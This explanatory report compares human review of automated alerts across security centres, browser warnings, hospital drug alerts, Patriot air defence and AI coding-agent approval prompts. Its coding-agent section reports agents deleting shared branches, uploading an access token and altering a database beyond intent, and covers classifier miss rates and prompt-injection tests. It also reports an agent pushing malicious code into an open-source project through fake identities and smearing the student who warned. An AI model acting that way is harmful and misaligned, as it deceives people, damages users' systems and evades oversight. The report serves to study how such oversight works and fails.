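An action that a cap keeps from the reviewer goes ahead unless a machine blocks it. Even in Turan's model, a cap helps only if the guard is good at choosing what to leave out. If the guard let a random 45 of the 125 actions proceed without review, about 59% of the dangerous ones would get through, compared with 52% if the reviewer saw all 125 in random order. The random cap does worse because even a tired reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

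A cap strict enough to allow thorough work would exclude almost all alerts at a busy centre. At 45 minutes an investigation, the seven staff in the Ponemon survey could handle about 75 alerts a day, less than 2% of the 4,330 they receive. Even with the better ranking method and the same assumptions as before, those 75 would include fewer than half of the true alerts. A centre would need to let software close many routine alerts, or let analysts spend much less time on them.

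What happens to unreviewed items therefore matters as much as the size of the cap. Blocking them may stop an attack but may also shut down a call centre, while letting them through may allow an attack to go unnoticed. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that before the US retailer Target was breached in 2013, its security staff had switched off the automatic deletion of malicious files. The software detected the attackers' malware but did not delete it, and a team in Minneapolis ignored the alert. Attackers can also exploit high alert volumes.

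A centre can check whether its cap excludes real alerts by having analysts review a random sample of the excluded ones. But the sample may take a long time to reveal a problem. If three of 4,000 unreviewed alerts a day were real, a daily sample of ten would include one about every four months.

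## Security warnings in web browsers

A browser warning blocks the page until the user decides what to do, whereas a security analyst can leave an alert unopened. The browser user usually has no security training and is in the middle of something else. Browser makers have responded by adding friction to the decision. Because browsers can report what users click, the effects are unusually well documented outside the laboratory.

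The main studies cover three kinds of warning. Malware warnings appear for sites listed as spreading harmful software, and phishing warnings for sites listed as tricking people into giving away passwords. A certificate warning appears when the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the right site over a secure connection. Sites prove their identity with a certificate, a digital document from a trusted authority. The warning can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, since an interceptor normally cannot produce a valid certificate, but it also appears when the owner of an honest site has forgotten to renew one. If an attack is certain, the browser blocks the site completely. Otherwise the user can leave or click through to the site.

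### Click-through rates in 2013

Early laboratory studies suggested that most people ignore certificate warnings. In one of them, however, 46% of participants later said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) instead measured how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in everyday browsing, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it.

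| Warning | Firefox: clicked through | Firefox: clicks needed | Chrome: clicked through | Chrome: clicks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 1 | 23.2% | 2 |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 1 | 18.0% | 2 |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 3 | 70.2% | 1 |

Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, so the share of users who leave the site is close to a hit rate for avoiding real threats. That share was between 77% and 93%, far higher than laboratory studies had suggested. Click-through rates for certificate warnings are harder to interpret because many of those warnings are false alarms. The rates do not distinguish users who recognised a harmless error from users who did not read the warning.

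Decision times suggest that many users did not read Chrome's certificate warning. Of those who clicked through it, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users opened the fuller explanation only 1.6% of the time. They also clicked through the most common certificate error, an unrecognised issuer, faster and more often (82%) than an expired certificate (57%). Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. Familiarity with the site may also explain it, because a site with an unrecognised issuer triggers the warning on every visit, whereas an expired certificate is unexpected.

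The table gives mixed evidence on whether extra clicks deter users. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks to bypass and had less than half the click-through rate of Chrome's, but Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took more clicks than Firefox's and had higher click-through rates. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as they have to.

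Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates came from differences in which warnings were counted. Chrome did not let users bypass certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its rate excluded warnings that people might have heeded. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also stored exceptions by default, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. If someone heeded the warning for one site and clicked through to another site nine times, Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90%.

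### Making the safe choice the easy one

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The new warning replaced technical wording with a short statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. The old design had given both choices equal prominence, but the new one made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced".

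A mid-2014 experiment randomly assigned users of test versions of Chrome to one of four warnings, each shown more than 4,000 times. Adherence is the share of warnings after which the user did not continue to the site.

| Wording | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design raised adherence by 26 points, while the new wording had little effect. After Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% about four months later, so novelty cannot fully explain the increase. But most users saw at most one certificate warning a month, so the figures are weak evidence of how people who see several a day would respond.

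The experiment did not separate the effects of the blue button and the hidden link. In an earlier test, the team put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome, and adherence rose to only 44%. Felt and colleagues estimate that hurdles such as extra clicks improve adherence by 2% to 15%, depending on how complex each step is. The extra click therefore probably explains some, but not most, of the rise.

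The redesign seems to have raised adherence largely by changing what an inattentive person does, rather than by making users examine the warning more carefully. Someone who presses the most prominent button without reading now leaves the site, whereas before they might well have continued to it. In a survey with two possible answers, only 49% of people who read the new wording correctly said that the danger was a hacker reading their email rather than malware. That was better than the 38% for the old wording, but no better than guessing.

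This protection takes little effort, but in signal detection terms it looks more like a lower threshold for leaving a site than a better ability to spot attacks. Suppose 5 of every 100 certificate warnings are real attacks, and users respond to real and false warnings alike. For every 100 warnings, raising adherence from 37% to 62% would protect about one more user from an attack and turn about 24 more away from harmless sites. The true proportions are unknown because Chrome's reports did not show which warnings were real.

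### Chrome's warnings in 2026

Chrome has since extended this kind of friction to more sites. In October 2026, Google began showing all users a prompt by default before unencrypted connections, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). The prompt lets users choose "go back" or "continue to site" (Decipher, *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing*, 2025). Under the plan in *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), it covers the first visit to any public site without encryption.

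According to Oberoi's *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (2026), Chrome does not keep repeating its new prompt for insecure websites the user has approved, and Google expects most people to see it rarely. This limits the repetition that Akhawe and Felt worried about in 2013, though one careless approval also prevents later warnings about the same site. No click-through rates for the new prompt seem to be public yet.

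Full-page certificate warnings may also become more common for a while. Google plans to show them in Chrome from 15 March 2027 for sites whose certificates depend on P-256 signing keys (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). The warnings pressure site owners to replace their certificates in time, but if many are late, users will see warnings about sites that no one is attacking.

### How attention fades with repetition

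Researchers at Brigham Young University in the US studied whether changing a warning's appearance could slow habituation. *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) used eye tracking in a single laboratory session and found that warnings whose appearance changed held attention better than conventional ones. One session could not show whether the advantage would last, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran two longer experiments, reported in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*.

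In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour in a brain scanner on each of five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 40 different security warnings, four times each per day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same. The other half varied, appearing with a symbol or a red background, or jiggling or growing. Participants rated how serious each warning was, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

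As warnings repeated, activity in the brain's visual areas fell, and so did the average number of eye fixations (places on the image where the eyes came to rest), from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. For the changing warnings, the number of fixations fell about a third more slowly within a session and about a fifth more slowly across the days, but overnight recovery was no better.

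These measurements show that repetition reduces how much people look at a warning, even when they are trying to judge it, but not that it makes their decisions worse. A user might glance at a familiar warning, recognise it and correctly leave the page. Participants in the scanner also saw 260 images a day, far more than anyone would see in normal use.

### Three weeks of permission warnings

The second experiment measured decisions at a more realistic pace. For 15 weekdays, students visited an app store on their own Android phones, chose three of ten unfamiliar apps to install, and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Some were harmless, such as changing the wallpaper, but four were risky, such as recording audio at any time or charging purchases to the user's credit card. The researchers told the students not to install apps that requested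 any of the risky ones, and tested them on the list beforehand. The store was in fact the researchers' own, and the apps were safe.

The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them and changed each time for the other 47. The changing warning had 16 designs, which the researchers introduced four at a time to keep them novel.

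| Warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed appearance | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The fixed warning lost much of its effect in three weeks. The rarity of risky permissions can't explain this, because 37% of the warnings listed one. The changing warning also became less effective, but by much less. The odds of rejecting a risky app started at about 6.7 to 1 in both groups and fell to 1.2 to 1 (a 55% rejection rate) with the fixed warning and 3.2 to 1 with the changing one. If the odds had kept falling at the same proportional rate, the rejection rate with the changing warning would also have reached 55% after about seven weeks. The decline might have levelled off before then, but the experiment was too short to tell.

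The students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it was equally true in both groups, yet only one group's performance fell so far. This is a good argument that appearance matters, though both kinds of learning may have contributed to the decline. The percentages are also hit rates with no matching false alarm rate, so they do not show whether students who saw changing warnings rejected more harmless apps.

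Rest seemed to help. After a break of a day or more, the odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high. This result is less certain than the main one because it would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

### Kinds of friction

Different kinds of friction work in different ways, so evidence for one may not support another.

| Friction | How it is meant to work | Likely weakness |
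|---|---|---|
| Delay | The user has time to read before the button becomes active | People can wait without reading |
| Extra clicks | Going ahead takes effort and looks like the wrong choice | People who have already decided keep clicking |
| Changed appearance | The warning looks new and attracts attention | The novelty wears off |
| Typed reason | The reviewer must find a ground for overriding the machine | A stock phrase may be enough |
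| Judgment first | The reviewer has an independent view to compare with the machine's | The independent view may be wrong |

The browser studies offer little direct evidence on whether delaying users makes them more cautious. People who turned back at Chrome's certificate warning had spent longer on it than those who clicked through, but cautious people may just read more. Making everyone wait 3.5 seconds would not necessarily make the people who click through more cautious. In the visual search experiments, people still tended to miss rare targets when they were forced to wait.

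Unlike a click, a typed reason gives a colleague something to check later, but it can be a poor test of whether the reviewer thought about the case. In a study by Moosmann and colleagues, security analysts often decided correctly without giving a correct reason. Requiring a correct reason would have delayed many good decisions, while accepting any text would have let empty reasons through.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

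Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer should prevent them from simply accepting it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* provides some support for this, reporting research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 and summarised in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), had a less encouraging result. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked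 directly.

One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance overall. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Less deference should have helped in that block, because a physician could be right only by disagreeing with the AI.

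One possible explanation is that the physicians' first judgments were poor. In the final block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds with the visual information. Judging first can protect people's correct opinions from a machine's errors, but it does not help them form one. It might even make them hold on to an initial mistake. The 13-point difference may also be partly due to chance, since there were only 48 physicians and Neely gives no margin of error.

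The study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and a real system would rarely fail as abruptly as the one in the study. The results are therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but they are a good reason not to assume that judging first works. The method also takes a lot of work, because the reviewer must examine every case as if there were no machine.

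### When the reviewer cannot click through

The strongest kind of friction blocks the action. In 2013, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings gave users no option to proceed. For most people, this meant going without a web page, but blocking an action in a hospital can do more harm.

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a near hard stop at two hospitals in Philadelphia. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, is more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. When a clinician tried to prescribe one to a patient already on the other, the computer blocked the order. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacist, or by typing that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians typed this reason for only seven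 alerts.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 equivalent orders in the control group.

The alert also disrupted the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and one critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board considered the risk serious enough to stop the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the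 control group.

If the clinicians with the alert had responded like the control group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded. Instead 111 did, which is 85 more, or roughly 21 for each disrupted treatment. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so these figures don't show whether it did more good than harm. Some of the 85 changes may have spared a patient a serious bleed, but not necessarily all of them made a difference.

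Even this alert became less effective. The share of successful responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, though it stayed above the control group's. The 55 clinicians who triggered the alert saw it only three or four times each on average, so its repetition probably doesn't fully explain the decline. They may have been tired of computer alerts in general, or have learned from colleagues how to get the order through.

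## Approval prompts for AI coding agents

The hospital's drug alert interrupted each clinician only three or four times during the trial, whereas an AI coding agent can interrupt its user dozens or hundreds of times a day. These agents use a language model to write, run and fix software, and the user is often the only person who sees a risky command before it runs.

### How a coding agent asks permission

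The model in a coding agent proposes actions, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), and a surrounding program carries them out and returns the results. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with hundreds of these steps. The agent works with the user's privileges, so it can delete or send almost anything the user could.

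Before some actions, a coding agent shows the user the proposed command and waits for a decision. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally did this for every file write and shell command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Users could refuse, approve, or approve and turn off further prompts for similar commands. Some other agents ask less often. Of the six that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the model change project files without a prompt.

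An approval prompt prevents a harmful action only if the user rejects it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token, and a third tried to alter a live database. The agents were trying to help but went further than the users intended.

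Reading an approval prompt carefully may not be enough, because the prompt shows the command and not its effects. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code is in that file. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). People publish such reports when something has gone wrong or they have found a flaw, so the figures show how review fails but not how often it does.

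### What the approval rates show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the rejection rate had more than halved. This might reflect growing fatigue or a better model that proposed fewer bad commands.

Neither rate proves that users were rubber-stamping, and Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It notes that users, by contrast, reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work.

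Users evidently do read plans, but they could reject far more plans than commands even if they examined both equally carefully. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and can then say what to change. Many of the 39% probably disagreed about what to build and saw no danger.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users approved commands before seeing them. That may be reasonable on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, but elsewhere it removes the defence that human review provides.

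### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured the hit rate among programmers with a method similar to threat image projection. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The replacement changed only the displayed text, so approving it did no damage.

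Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full results:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
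| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check after auto mode. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline could reflect habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the command appeared at a random point. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

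Most of the failure came from the testers' low initial stop rate of 17% rather than from the later decline. If a cap or a break had kept every tester at 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. The low initial rate also contradicts Turan's capacity model, in which a fresh reviewer catches everything.

### Weighing the experiment

The 75-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the testers' 13.6% is only about two points. What the gap means for programmers at work is less clear.

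The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Like many participants in an early laboratory study of browser warnings, they may have clicked through because they felt safe or wanted to finish. But knowing that someone was evaluating them should have helped, and a dangerous command unrelated to the agent's work should have stood out.

Unlike airport screeners with TIP, the testers saw only one test threat each, so they had no chance to learn from a miss. The experiment measured attention with a test threat but did not examine whether regular test threats would improve it.

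The comparison includes no false alarm rates, but Anthropic's other data provide a rough substitute. An earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own traffic, and users in ordinary work reject 3% of all prompts. If those rates had applied in the experiment, *d′* would have been about 3.9 for the check and 0.8 for the testers. The calculation mixes different groups of people and versions of the software, but it suggests that the check was better than the testers at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, and that a few testers were reading the prompts.

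The biggest gap in the design is that every tester saw the ordinary prompt, and no group had a cap on prompts, added friction or rotation. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against human review in general, though it is strong evidence against the ordinary prompt. If Anthropic had given half of the testers an improved prompt, it would have had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 13.6% to 20%.

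Anthropic also published the result while explaining a change to its own product, in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. It did not name the vendor or list the commands. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that teams and businesses using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims.

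### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

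These are shares of flagged sessions only, so they do not measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At the reported shares, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would be seriously harmful. If the systems flagged both modes at the same rate, auto mode would look much better. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates.

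Users also chose their mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier, which would make manual review look worse than it is. The production figures are consistent with the experiment but would be weak evidence on their own.

### The automated check

Auto mode began as a trial in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Later versions of Claude Code made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed in November. Sessions without a user present still start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, as do sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules.

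In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit most files in the project without a check, partly because programmers can usually undo edits with version control. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks them. Its fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about any actions the first one flagged.

The second pass makes the classifier less strict. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, in a set of 52 that agents had attempted in real sessions, from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second pass could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

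The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because an attacker could have planted instructions there. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

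### Whether the fallback keeps human review alive

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

This improves the reviewer's job in one respect, because prompts are few and each concerns an action the classifier has already found suspicious. But false alarms alone will seldom trigger these prompts. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless checked actions to produce twenty blocks. The user who then sees a prompt may not have followed the work that led up to it. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which also gives the user a reason to approve.

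The fallback does not catch dangerous commands that the classifier allows, because nobody is asked about them. If no user is present and the program has no other way to request permission, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues working.

Anthropic has largely stopped using human review as the normal defence for individual commands. Users can restore some of it with rules that force a prompt for chosen actions, such as sending code to a shared repository. In auto mode, a user who wants to lift a block by messaging the agent must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" does not lift the block, because the user has not specified which branch the agent may overwrite. Writing such a message takes more thought than a click, though Anthropic gives no figures on how carefully users do it. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes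 changes to live systems themselves.

### Outside tests of the classifier

Anthropic arranged two outside tests before the change. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

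Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, it is hard to tell from this test how much the classifier added.

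In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test at Singapore Management University. They used 682 tasks in which carelessly carrying out a legitimate request would cause harm, and 102 in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly destroyed a file. Each of the 102 had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approval method | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
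|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Auto mode reduced harm only modestly, and with 102 tasks its advantage on hidden harm could be due to chance. The researchers used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the test does not measure what Claude Code users get. The runs without approval also used a different surrounding program, which may account for part of the difference.

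Caper is the researchers' own system, so they had an interest in its success. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what changes, and shows the changes to a model that decides whether to keep them. When the same kind of model had to decide from the conversation and the command alone, it let through less harm than auto mode (17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks) but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked more commands overall but wasn't much better at telling harmful tasks from safe ones. Showing the model the recorded changes cut the false blocks to 1.0%.

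A human reviewer cannot always tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. The command "make clean" may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the prompt does not show. Even a perfectly attentive user would have to read that file or else approve or refuse the command without knowing its effect.

### Better prompts or fewer decisions

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks repeated approval cannot work because attention fades. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says reviewers start well, then do an "okay job" and soon a poor one. He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, but not after weeks of false ones. Anthropic's experiment supports his claim that reviewers get worse, but not his claim that they start well.

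Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity in Amazon's logs, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does, even if they didn't approve each step. Amazon also prohibits some destructive actions outright and limits each agent's privileges. Accountability may make people more careful about what they let an agent do, but they are held to account only after the damage is done, and Brandwine offers no measurements.

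Amazon still uses some human review. In March 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company then added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. The new reviews are compatible with Brandwine's view, because an engineer who checks a finished change makes far fewer decisions than a user who approves every command.

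Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human reviewers but change their working conditions. Reviewers would sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between work with and without AI, and have them regularly practise the underlying task unaided. Planted errors would show when someone had stopped checking, and anyone who missed one could be given a break or retraining.

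Besides individual bad commands, Mitchell and colleagues worry about how approvals could shape later agents. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve, and later agents may produce confident summaries that are even harder to examine. They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen.

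They report no trial of these measures on coding agents, and they acknowledge that users may dislike the friction and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. The browser experiments give friction some support, since warnings that changed their appearance lost less of their effect over three weeks than static ones. Breaks and rotation look less promising by themselves, because fresh testers still missed five in six dangerous commands. Planted errors would be easy to try, since Anthropic has already shown that a developer can change the text of an approval prompt without running anything dangerous.

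Zhong and colleagues would ask people to make only the few decisions that matter. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, which nobody can undo. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions than the usual prompts and had the same success rate. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage, leaving the other three for the user to catch in the final review.

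It is unknown whether users would catch them. Users could approve a long list of changes at the end of a session without reading that either, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. Irreversible actions are also hard to identify in advance. Of the incidents and attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection whose outcome was known, 40% caused losses that the user could not fully recover, often through ordinary deletions. Willison prefers to rely less on any reviewer, human or machine, by keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

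### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the human maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code from an AI agent, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI was running a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safety filters off. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, tried to insert the code into the real project, and it invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it.

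The maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who had warned that the proposed change would install malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then used a false account to try to discredit him. AISI says a member of the public had opened the suspect code in an isolated environment, which lets people see what code does before trusting it.

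This was a very different task from answering permission prompts. The maintainer had to consider a single change from a stranger in their own project, and had a warning from someone with no stake in the agent's work. AISI does not treat the refusal as proof that such review is dependable. It says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and that the outcome depended on people's vigilance because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

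## Patriot air defence crews before and after 2003

A missile crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire, whereas an AI coding agent can usually wait for its user to answer a prompt. Patriot, which entered service in 1984, is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), its radar can track more than 100 potential targets, and the control station, which typically has three operators, is the only staffed part of a Patriot unit. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these stations.

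During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. After the first shootdown, commanders added a step meant to give people a second look before the system fired, but it did not prevent the second.

### Two ways to fire

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

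Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote *Patriot Wars* after working with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles that the US deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person authorised it to start, Safeguard's computer would control the battle. Planners would tolerate a high risk of error because Safeguard was meant for nuclear war and would engage its targets at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded airspace, where mistaken identity is more likely.

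The automatic mode stayed mostly all-or-nothing despite this difference. The computer classified an object, assessed whether it was hostile and began the engagement. Hawley found few "decision leverage points" where the crew could influence the process. An operator could halt the engagement, but first had to notice a problem with the classification, and had very little time to act.

The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. Patriot's apparent success made the Army more confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the Army's system and training developers. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement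 the default.

US rules also required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody clearly defined the term. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how several failures led to the mistake:

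- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to match the Tornado's descent.
- The aircraft did not answer the battery's encrypted identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew.
- The battery did not have the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

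The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the jet's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a missile, and the crew had little information to question the computer's classification. Automation bias may have contributed, but a more sceptical crew might have fired too. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

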